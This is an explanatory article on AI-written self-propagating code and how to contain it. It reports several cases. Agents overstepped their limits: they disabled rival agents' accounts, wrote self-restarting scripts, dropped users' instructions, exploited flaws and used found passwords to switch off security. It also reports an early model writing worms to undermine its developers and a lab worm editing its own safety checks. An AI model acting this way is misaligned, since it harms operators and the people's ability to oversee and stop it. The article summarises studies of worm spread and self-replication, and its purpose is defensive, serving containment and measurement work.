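# Containing self-propagating code written by AI agents

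## Self-propagating code and the ways to contain it

Self-propagating code makes running copies of itself, on one machine or across several. A program whose copies travel between machines over a network is a worm. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) describe worms as programs that exploit security or policy flaws in widely used services. They distinguish worms from viruses, which infect files that would not otherwise move and so depend on someone opening or running those files, but they acknowledge that the line is blurry. Worms first became widely known in 1988, when the Morris worm, an experiment, escaped onto the early internet.

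A person wrote that worm, and for decades people wrote the others. More recently, in published experiments, AI agents have written programs that restart or copy themselves, and researchers have built worms in which a language model works out how to attack each new machine. Containment means using technical boundaries to limit what such code can reach, whatever the code attempts or its author intends.

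### What an agent can do on a machine

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. The model produces text, the surrounding software (the harness) turns that text into an action, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote, lists the usual parts: the model, external tools and data, memory, planning workflows, and the privileges that the operator grants. Some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

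Four kinds of access matter most here. A shell is a text interface to the operating system that lets an agent run any program its account may run, including one it has just written. The file system holds the agent's current project and often configuration files and other people's work. A network connection lets the agent install software and call services, and may let it reach other machines. A credential is a password, key or token that gives whoever holds it access to a system. All four are common. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* discusses, can reach the user's files, shell and network because a coding agent is not much use without them.

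The blast radius of an agent or program is the most damage it could do with the access it has. This depends on its permissions and capability, not on its intentions. For example, an agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, however badly the agent goes wrong.

A program that an agent starts can keep running after the agent's session ends, because the operating system gives it its own process, which doesn't necessarily end when the harness stops calling the model. The program may also start again after a reboot. Operating systems can run programs at a set time, at login or when the machine starts, and backup jobs and software updaters depend on these features. Weaver and colleagues catalogued worms that began running through scheduled jobs and login scripts. Security people call this persistence, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, points out that the features that allow it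 can also run with elevated permissions. An ordinary script runs without calling the model that wrote it, so the model's training can no longer restrain it.

One remedy is to delete the whole environment in which the code ran. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's web chat product, the code runs on the company's servers, in a container whose files last only for that session. A program left there would disappear when the session ended, but a copy that had already reached another machine would survive. Agents are also becoming harder to stop by closing a window. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes agents that run as long-lived processes with saved workspaces, memory files and scheduled tasks, so the end of a session means little for them.

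### Four meanings of self-replication

Reports about AI use "self-replication" for several different things, and a result about one of them can easily pass for a result about another.

The most limited kind of self-propagating code restarts itself on one machine, such as a script that loops indefinitely or that another program relaunches whenever it stops. It needs only permission to run programs, not a vulnerability or a network. Agents with conflicting instructions used scripts of this kind against each other on a shared machine, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes those scripts in what it calls "self-replicating malware".

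A worm is code that spreads between machines. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks that their authors chose beforehand. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built inside an isolated test network. It instead used a language model to examine each target and generate an attack for it.

Instructions can also spread from agent to agent. An agent reads text in a message or document, saves some version of it, and later rereads that version and passes it on. Zha and Wang stress that this requires no software flaw, since each agent only does things it has permission to do. Guan and colleagues note that the language model is the medium or the target when instructions spread, whereas their worm uses the model to carry out the attack.

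Finally, a model can copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, together with its harness. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into deliberately vulnerable servers and install a working model there, which could then attack the next server. A copied model needs far more storage and computing power than an ordinary script. The largest one they copied takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre graphics processors, so most machines on the internet could not host it.

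Air and colleagues also separate whether a system can replicate if it tries (capability) from whether it tries (propensity). Their prompts told the agents to replicate, so the results concern only capability. For propensity, they cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had reported no spontaneous replication attempts in its evaluations.

The direct problem for containment is the restarting program and the worm, which both consist of processes and connections that an operating system or a network can block. Spreading instructions are evidence about how many agents might come to take the same harmful action without their operators wanting it, and self-copying models are evidence about how far a spread could go without human help. The categories overlap in practice. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could install its language model on machines with a suitable graphics processor, and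 copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those machines.

### The life of a worm

Guan and colleagues divide what a worm does into discovery, exploitation and replication. Weaver and colleagues separate how the code travels from how it starts running, which is more useful to a defender because different controls apply to each. Combined, the two accounts give four stages: finding a target, gaining access, copying, and starting the copy.

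Many worms find targets by scanning, which means probing one network address after another. Others use lists of machines, including lists already stored on the infected computer. Scanning looks very different from normal traffic, and Weaver and colleagues describe defences, already available in 2003, that detect it and restrict the scanning machine's connections. These defences work against scanning worms regardless of the flaw each one exploits. They work less well against a worm that uses local lists, because it contacts only a few machines, all plausible destinations. Segmentation, which divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them, helps in both cases because a worm can't reach a machine without a path to it, even if it has the address.

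Gaining access usually means exploiting a software flaw or a careless configuration, or logging in with a credential found elsewhere. Moving from one compromised system to others connected to it is called lateral movement. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that intruders sometimes do this with legitimate credentials and the network's own tools, which can be harder to notice. Patching is the classic control at this stage, and if a worm has a fixed list of exploits, patching those flaws is enough to stop it spreading. Guan and colleagues argue that this no longer holds once a model generates the attacks, because closing one way in leaves the others open, including default passwords and misconfigurations that no vendor will ever patch. Their worm did not need zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about. Patching therefore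 has to be combined with exposing fewer services, giving each account fewer rights, and making each credential work on only one system.

The code then has to reach the victim machine. Some worms send themselves as part of the attack. Others have the victim machine fetch the main program over a separate connection, as Blaster did in 2003. An egress control, a rule enforced on traffic leaving an environment, can block such a transfer. The strictest common form is an allowlist, which permits traffic only to listed destinations. Egress controls are less effective against a copy that travels inside traffic they have to allow.

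A copy on a disk does nothing until something runs it. The fastest worms start immediately, through the service they have just broken into. Others wait for a scheduled job, a login or a careless click, which can take days or weeks and gives the defender time to find the copy. Rules about which programs may run apply at this stage. Another precaution here, which Weaver and colleagues recommend for services that are always on, is to limit what those services can access, so that code running inside them inherits little access.

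A worm must complete every stage to infect each new machine, so completely blocking any one stage is enough to stop it. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, most individual attempts to exploit a machine failed, but the worm still spread because other copies kept trying. A control that only makes each attempt less likely to succeed therefore slows the spread. The delay may still be very useful, but only if somebody uses the extra time.

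### Preventing the behaviour and bounding its effects

Developers can use training, instructions to the model, and classifiers that screen its inputs or actions to try to keep an agent from writing self-propagating code. Containment limits what happens if the agent writes it anyway. Anthropic describes model-level measures as shaping what an agent tends to do, and the environment as limiting what it is able to do.

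Preventive measures can work very well and still miss some cases. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, prompt injection attacks, which use hostile text to redirect an agent, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An automated check on Claude Code stopped roughly 83% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Human approval was a less reliable safeguard than one might hope, since users accepted about 93% of permission requests.

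A small failure rate per session can become a large risk over many sessions. If each session independently has probability $p$ of starting self-propagating code, the chance that at least one of $n$ sessions does so is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in a thousand and $n$ at a thousand, that chance is about 63%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured $p$ for ordinary deployments. One start may be enough for the code to spread, because a plain script can keep copying itself without the model failing again.

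Sometimes a model also has no clear reason to refuse a harmful request. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the agent's own user, a safeguard that relies on the user's intentions had little evidence that anything was wrong. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing connection would have protected them regardless of who wrote the prompt or why. Preventing misuse at the model level is even harder when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Air and colleagues note that fine-tuning can remove such a model's safety training, and Guan and colleagues conclude that a model vendor's controls, however good, could not have stopped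 their worm.

Tight boundaries make an agent less useful. The throwaway container keeps possible damage very small partly because the agent inside it cannot touch the user's files. Boundaries also fail. In Anthropic's experience, the mature sandboxing software held, but the components the company had built around it broke. Where no strong boundary is available, operators have to rely on preventive measures, and even behind a good boundary these measures reduce how often anything tests it. An operator should therefore first decide the worst outcome to allow and enforce that limit, then use training and screening to make bad outcomes rare within it.

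### The defender's tasks

The first step in containment is to find out what agents have done, under what conditions, and which of those conditions a given deployment shares. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend this kind of threat modelling before deployment. They also advise operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prefer reversible arrangements over efficient ones.

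The next step is to estimate how fast the code spreads and compare that with the reaction time, which runs from the first infection until a countermeasure takes effect. In experiments by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which they compared with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. Their targets were easy, so a worm would spread more slowly through a well-defended network. The gap is still wide enough that a plan should not depend on someone noticing the infection first, and the boundaries need to be in place beforehand.

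Isolating execution is the first of those boundaries. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US standards agency, defines a sandbox as a restricted, controlled environment for running software that may be malicious. It may be a container, which usually shares the core of its host's operating system, or a virtual machine, which has its own. The mechanism that enforces the restrictions has to be outside the sandbox. Guan and colleagues saw their agent rewrite its own code to get around local security controls, and they treated nothing inside the virtual machine as a security boundary.

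Restricting network paths limits how far code can spread if it escapes the sandbox, or if the sandbox already has a network connection. Guan and colleagues used a flat test network, where every machine could reach every other, which they call the worst case. Limiting credentials helps protect the paths that must stay open. The six agencies recommend giving each task only the access it needs, with credentials that expire when the task is done. Better still, some credentials can be kept out of the sandbox entirely, so that code there can't steal them.

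Detection must not depend on trusting the suspected machine. The agencies advise isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and Guan and colleagues checked their worm's logged progress by probing the machines directly, because they knew the worm could alter itself. But isolation can also hinder detection. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around one of its agents also kept customers' security monitoring from covering activity inside it.

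Stopping a spread calls for a kill switch, a mechanism prepared in advance to halt running code or agents quickly. For a single agent, that may mean ending its processes and revoking its credentials. For a worm, it means stopping every copy, because the copies do not depend on the machine where the first one started. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies can compromise a repaired machine again, so a defender who restores machines one at a time on an open network may see them reinfected. It is safer to cut the paths between machines first, then replace the exposed credentials, and only then restore the machines from a known good state.

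## Cases in which agents wrote self-replicating code

The fullest published account of agents writing self-replicating code comes from an experiment Anthropic described in August 2026, in which nobody had asked the agents to write such code. Three instances of one Claude model each ran on their own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held the Python backend (the part that runs on a server) of an application. Each instance had instructions to rewrite that backend in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and none knew at the start that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

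### Three agents and one backend

Each time one agent deployed its version, it replaced another's, so the agents kept finding their work undone. Instances of every model soon treated this as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work. They disabled one another's user accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs. Some disguised their code as another agent's. Anthropic calls the results "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". The agents could do much of this without breaking in, because at least some of them already had full administrator rights. One instance of Mythos Preview noted in its written reasoning that it could use those rights to lock the others out, and weighed the possible harm to "real colleagues" against an endless deployment war.

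Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access. In others, all but one agent refused to continue, which Anthropic calls passivity. A truce required every agent to agree to a resolution. About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved.

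The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out first and only later reversed this and negotiated. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in a file or commit message, and asked for a human to step in, but the code had already run by then. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents reached a truce by holding a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers dropped their users' instructions without asking those users.

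Anthropic omits several details that would be useful for planning containment. It gives rates for how episodes ended but not for self-replicating code, and an episode that ended in passivity may or may not have involved a script that restarted itself. It also does not explain how any of the code replicated. Its examples are programs that loop and relaunch, and it reports no spread to machines outside the test.

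Anthropic says that behaviour it had observed in real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details. The behaviour could have been agents acting on clashing instructions, sabotage, or self-replicating scripts. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* repeated the remark just after describing the malware, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had found such malware at a customer's site, which Anthropic did not say.

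### Overload without hostility

Agents can also do damage with persistent programs even when they aren't in conflict with anyone. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

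These programs did not attack anything or copy themselves, and a cap on requests per agent would have prevented the flood. According to Anthropic, the flood happened because instances of the same model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. For example, when 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. The same bad idea can therefore appear on many machines at once without any code spreading between them.

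### Other documented cases

Researchers have also deliberately had models replicate. Guan and colleagues built a laboratory worm, and Zhou and Freeman (2026) ran tests on household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Cases where nobody asked for replication are much rarer.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examine an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found instances of the model trying to write self-propagating worms to undermine its developers' intentions, but thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, does not give the number of attempts.

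The system card also gives reasons to interpret these results cautiously. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and in none did it use an ordinary assistant's instructions. The early version also had a serious fault, later reduced by Anthropic, that made it too willing to follow harmful instructions from operators. Apollo's tests were not repeated on the finished model, although Anthropic believed from similar scenarios that it behaved much like other released models. The tests therefore show that an early version of a 2025 model sometimes turned to a worm as a means to some other goal, but they provide little evidence of how the released version would behave.

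*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving rates of self-replication, but it counted something milder, trials in which an agent made more copies of a service than its task required. The study put 21 models in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, which runs a service as several identical copies and can add or remove them. The models' instructions did not mention replication. In one setting, the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore it to health. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies and the agent had to keep the service available. Each model had ten trials per setting.

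The results differed greatly between the two settings. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies under heavy load, but did so in 90% of trials when copies were disappearing. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 60% of trials under heavy load and 30% when copies were disappearing. Zhang and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Adding copies is a sensible way to do both tasks, and in the second setting the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a separate deployment that the removals would not reach. The agents also used the cluster's ordinary management commands, not self-replicating programs of their own. The study does show that a model's behaviour in one task may be a very poor guide to its behaviour in another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025)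 isn't independent confirmation, because it came from the same laboratory in Shanghai and took the same approach.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, the security company Dreadnode reported in 2026 that models may try to modify code to defeat competing systems when their permissions are not properly restricted. ThaiCERT does not mention self-replication in that case.

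### Attacks during routine work

Before an agent writes hostile code of any kind, it has to choose to attack something as a way to finish its job. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by the security company Irregular in March 2026, examines that step. Irregular built the network of a fictional company and gave routine jobs there to agents running on publicly available models from the leading developers. None of the agents wrote self-replicating code.

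In the first scenario, a user asked for a fact that appeared only in a restricted document. The research agent reported that it lacked access. A supervising agent, instructed not to take no for an answer, kept demanding results until the research agent exploited a flaw in the document system and retrieved the page. In the second, security software blocked an agent's download to a backup server. The agent found an administrator's password in a file and used it to turn the protection off. In the third, two agents that wrote social media posts hid a password in one so that a filter would not detect it.

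In the last two scenarios, a malicious user wanted malware on the server or a password made public. The user did not tell the agents to defeat any protection; the agents worked that out themselves. Irregular also says, without giving rates, that the agents refused in most runs of the social media scenario and that the backup agent was very likely to stop once it saw the block.

The fictional company had left an administrator's password where an agent could read it and ran a document system with a secret key written into its source code, so Irregular is generous when it argues that the company's controls failed despite being well implemented. A stricter limit on what the agent could read would have stopped the second attack by keeping the password from it. Irregular's claim that such lapses are common is better supported, and it cites two cases from outside its own laboratory. In February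 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server met an authentication barrier, found another route to full administrator rights and used it. In the other case, a model collected access tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as belonging to a different user.

### What "pressure" means in these tests

Researchers often describe such behaviour as a response to pressure, meaning conditions that make stopping count as failure. The word need not imply that a model feels anything. Some researchers create pressure through the wording of the prompt, as when Irregular called a task urgent and told an agent not to accept errors. Others use an obstacle, such as a denied request or a rival that keeps undoing the agent's work. Pressure may also come from another agent that refuses to accept a failure, or from a threat to shut the agent down.

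The worst situation is one in which an agent has no permitted way to reach its goal and no acceptable way to give up. One of Irregular's writing agents had instructions not to return to the user until the post was published, but its partner refused to publish it. The two could argue indefinitely, and sometimes the partner gave in. An operator can easily remove some of this pressure by telling agents that reporting a failure is acceptable, although Irregular warns against relying on the prompt as a safeguard.

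Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a shutdown threat. They first added a rule to the overload task that forbade the agent to use cluster resources, and o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90% to 20%. When they also warned the agent that failure would lead to its shutdown and replacement, the rate rose to 30%, and the share of trials with too many copies rose from zero to 20%. They see a worrying tendency to ignore constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but these increases amount to one or two trials out of ten. The rule had a much larger effect than the threat, at least on some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, while Qwen3-32b, with its reasoning mode off, still replicated in 90% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in every trial, although the paper's text describes the Claude models as fully compliant.

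### Why the agents escalated

The contradictory instructions explain why the three agents got in each other's way, since each had a different target language and they could not all succeed. They do not fully explain the turf war, because Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 received the same instructions, and one nearly always reached a truce while the other usually did not. Anthropic reports no comparison group, such as three agents with the same target language, so it is unknown how much of the sabotage the contradiction caused.

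The agents may have escalated because they thought the others were enemies. Anthropic's account partly supports this, since truces tended to follow when agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. But stronger models may simply be better at both understanding the situation and negotiating. Telling the agents about the conflicting instructions at the start would help to separate these explanations.

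Some evidence suggests that training affects how agents treat rivals. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude began to lie and to threaten competitors in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make the model resist adversarial agents. It dropped that training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. But agents can also start attacks when they have no rival, as Irregular's research agent did when it could not open a page.

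Persistence on a blocked task fits more of the cases than any other explanation. It fits the turf war, Irregular's scenarios and the flooded job queue, and blocked tasks also played a part when agents escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. Anderson suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, makes agents overeager, so that small mistakes in their instructions could lead to surprising conflict. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internal workings indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive. But some agents in the turf war gave up, and many of Irregular's refused. The most likely explanation of the turf war is that persistence drove the escalation,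 the contradictory instructions kept the obstacle in place, and the assumption of hostility gave the agents a target.

All of these results might be artefacts of the tests. Models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does so at significant rates and does not always mention it. An agent that believes a conflict is a game may act more aggressively than it would in real work. Anthropic's assessment of incidents in which its models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises provides some evidence against this explanation. When its researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. However, the model was working on a security exercise, so the result might not apply to an agent rewriting a backend.

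The experiment's design may also have made the turf war worse than it would be in a typical deployment. Three copies of one model shared a machine for hours with powerful permissions, and Anthropic does not mention anyone answering when the copies asked for a human. But none of those conditions is very unusual. Two teams in one company could easily send agents to the same codebase with incompatible orders, and operators with a similar setup should take the experiment seriously, however rare the combination is elsewhere.

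### What a base rate would require

Nobody has published the base rate, which is the share of ordinary agent sessions in which an agent writes self-replicating code without being asked. The number of dramatic examples doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because researchers designed the tests to provoke bad behaviour and then reported the most striking results.

A useful measurement would need a definition that two reviewers could apply in the same way. Much legitimate software restarts itself, so the definition has to separate a service that an operator wanted to keep running from a script that an agent set up to resist being stopped. Reviewers would also need records of the processes that ran, since an agent's own account may omit them, and a random sample of real sessions. They would sort the sample by the conditions that seem to matter: whether the agent had a shell and administrator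 rights, how long it ran, whether it shared a machine with other agents, and whether its task was blocked. The wide variation that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that a single average across these conditions would mislead most operators.

The sample has to be large. Suppose that reviewers examine $n$ independent sessions and find no case. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data, which is approximately

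$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean set of 120 episodes would only rule out rates above about 2.5%. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 clean episodes, and ruling out rates above one in a million would take roughly three million.

Those figures assume that the sessions are independent, which Anthropic's experiments give good reason to doubt. If sessions come in groups of $m$ that share a model and a situation, statisticians divide the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of 30 and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, 3,000 sessions provide only as much information as about 770 independent ones. The same correlation makes a low average less reassuring, because the rare cases may all occur together.

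Automated screening would make it practical to check millions of sessions, but most of the flags would be false alarms. If one session in 100,000 contains self-replicating code, and the screen wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, about 99% of the flagged sessions will be harmless. People would have to check the flagged sessions, and also a random sample of the unflagged ones to find out what the screen misses.

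The companies that develop and host agents are best placed to measure how often agents write self-replicating code, because they have the session records. Anthropic could start smaller by counting how many of its 120 episodes per model contained such code. This would give the rate in one provocative setting, not a base rate. Repeating the experiment with compatible instructions or fewer permissions would show which conditions change that rate. Such tests are still uncommon. In August 2026, Anderson found hardly any evaluations of several agents together in developers' system cards.

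## How far AI-driven worms have spread in test networks

Several groups have measured how far self-replicating code can spread when researchers build it or ask for it, but nobody has measured how often agents write it unasked. Most of the results concern programs that carry a language model or send queries to one. These programs are much more elaborate than the restart scripts in Anthropic's turf war. A script that an agent leaves behind has less to copy, but it cannot work out a new attack when the old one fails.

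### The University of Toronto worm

The largest test of spread across a network took place at the University of Toronto, where Guan and colleagues built a fictional company's network from 33 virtual machines. These represented Linux servers, Windows machines, and small connected devices such as cameras and printers. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. The weaknesses were published software flaws or careless settings, such as default passwords and services that required no login. In each of 15 runs, the worm started on one attacking machine with no information about the network and operated for seven days without human help.

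On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level access to 23.1 machines, and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the 33-machine network. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations, with an average of 5.1. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that led to access.

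About 44% of attempts gained administrator access, and the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had broken into, so roughly 39% of attempts produced a copy. If attempts were independent, at least one of five attempts on a machine would succeed with probability $1-0.61^5$, or about 92%. But after a week of retries, more than a third of the network still had no copy. Some machines were probably much harder than others for every copy of the worm, because all the copies used the same model and shared its weaknesses, such as trouble with Windows commands.

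The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and the team did not fine-tune it. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to the harness, which supplied technical information, made the agent abandon failing approaches, and included ready-made tools for copying the worm. Without those tools, the agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself. An agent that wrote a worm while doing another job would have no such harness unless it built one, so 62% is probably a considerable overestimate of how far its code would spread in the same network.

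In the main runs, the worm did not install its model on the machines it captured, because the team had too few GPUs to run 15 networks that way. The copies used a shared pool of GPUs instead, and each sent its queries back through its ancestors to the first machine. In a separate test, where the agent already had administrator credentials, it set up a working local model and a new copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. A worm that runs entirely on stolen computing power is therefore plausible, but no run showed one spreading across a network. The main runs also did not test the claim that the worm has no single point of failure, because every copy depended on the first machine. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, told Live Science that the tiered design, in which machines with GPUs do the reasoning for weaker ones, made the worm particularly dangerous, but this is the part of the worm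 with the least evidence behind it.

In one run that Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, they had accidentally packaged a file of management passwords for the test network with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies, and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread across the network again. A plain script could do much the same with a password that works everywhere, since logging in takes no reasoning.

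In two other runs, the agent set a copy to restart if someone stopped it. Nobody had asked for this, and it did not count towards success. Because the agent had a general goal of keeping its copies running, this is weak evidence about agents with ordinary jobs, but it resembles the persistence Anthropic saw when agents acted to keep their own backends running.

### Why patching one flaw does not stop it

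Patching one flaw leaves the Toronto worm other ways to break in. Its attempts succeeded about equally often against the two kinds of planted weakness, averaging 52% across machines for published flaws and 55% for misconfigurations and other general weaknesses.

The worm can also exploit vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues included three machines with vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to public information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A traditional worm could exploit these vulnerabilities only if someone wrote and distributed new attack code.

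If a machine's only weakness is a published flaw, patching that flaw still keeps the worm out, which leaves the worm one fewer machine from which to attack others. All 15 runs used the same unpatched network, so they do not show how much partial patching would have slowed the spread. Defenders would have had some time to act, because the worm needed hundreds of model queries for each target and took about five days to reach half the network, an average doubling time of a little over a day. Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time as models and hardware improve.

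### How the researchers contained their worm

The team put its main controls outside the virtual machines, in the hypervisor, the software that runs them on the physical server. The hypervisor's filter blocked outgoing traffic by default. When the worm tried to download software, a proxy supplied packages from a store the researchers had filled beforehand, so the worm could behave as if it had internet access. The physical servers also blocked their own outgoing connections, in case anything got past the filter and proxy. One program checked the rules continuously, and another restored them if something disrupted them.

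The team added a launch attestation service, which the worm had to contact for permission before it could start. The service refused requests from outside the test network. It was meant to prevent accidents, such as a researcher starting the worm on a laptop. Guan and colleagues do not count it as a security boundary, because anyone with the source code can remove the check. The worm removed part of the check several times, after a fault in it had stopped new copies from starting. It also edited a list, stored in its own code, of machines it was not allowed to attack. The hypervisor's controls held throughout, and the team observed no escape.

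A review after the experiments found a minor gap in one filtering rule, which the team knows how to close. Some of the virtual machines needed direct access to a GPU, which weakens their separation from the server. Guan and colleagues also do not claim that their hypervisor was as hardened as those of large cloud providers. The remaining routes out would all have required a zero-day in well-maintained software. The worm had shown no ability to find one, although a stronger model might find one.

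To limit what others could learn from the work, the researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and they did not publish its code, the name of its model, or most of the harness. They consulted university officials and informed the Canadian government before publication, and they are setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access.

The proposed countermeasures are mostly established security practice applied more thoroughly. They include segmentation, fewer software packages on each machine, and zero-trust designs, which authenticate every request, even from inside the network. Organisations would also use AI agents to search their own systems for weaknesses, and would automate patch testing. For laboratories, experts would review containment plans separately from the science, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and kill switches.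 The test network had none of the recommended network defences, so it is unknown how much each would have slowed this worm.

### Copying the model itself

The Toronto worm always had a model to query. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether a system could also reproduce its model (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). They tested 32 models, most of them released in 2024. They told each agent to replicate itself as a new running instance and gave it valid credentials for a second container on the same physical server. The agent had to move its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the harness. An attempt succeeded only if both ran and answered requests.

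Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best each succeeded in seven, and one with only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. With only ten trials, a model that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of about 26%, by the same calculation used for clean sessions. More than 11 of the models may therefore be capable.

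OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged the risk from their own models minimal, but Pan and colleagues suggest that the companies' harnesses had not brought out the models' full abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute was also less alarmed in 2025. In its RepliBench tests, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many component tasks and were improving quickly. The two findings can be reconciled because RepliBench covers obtaining computing resources and staying on them for long periods, whereas the Fudan agents were given a suitable machine and only had to answer a greeting from it.

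The Fudan test is far from a worm, but its starting conditions are close to those of many coding agents, which already hold credentials for other machines. An agent with such credentials can copy a program to those machines without breaking in. Pan and colleagues also saw agents stop other processes in their way, and report cases where an agent with an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself. Those cases are better evidence of an inclination to self-copy than the main test is, but they are examples from scenarios designed to produce the behaviour.

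In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported more than 1,000 runs in which agents also had to break in. The agent had to attack a web application, find login details on the server, and install a working model there. Each application had a single, fairly simple vulnerability and no defences. The table gives results for the first target. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they had to install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their runs measure the skill needed for self-replication, but the models did not copy themselves.

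| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals, which is reasonable for a study of capability, especially since the refusals were inconsistent and depended on wording. The improvement took only nine months, the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

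The copies could also replicate. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and moved through servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different vulnerability each time, before the researchers stopped it. They had set up each machine so that the agent did not have to find the next target, and they report no success rate for such chains. In the more controlled tests with Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. At 9%, a copy would need about 11 attempts on average to produce one more copy.

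These low rates offer little reassurance about ordinary scripts, which contain no model. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but installed a working model in only two. It mostly failed at transferring the model and getting it to run, two steps that a script doesn't need.

### Household devices

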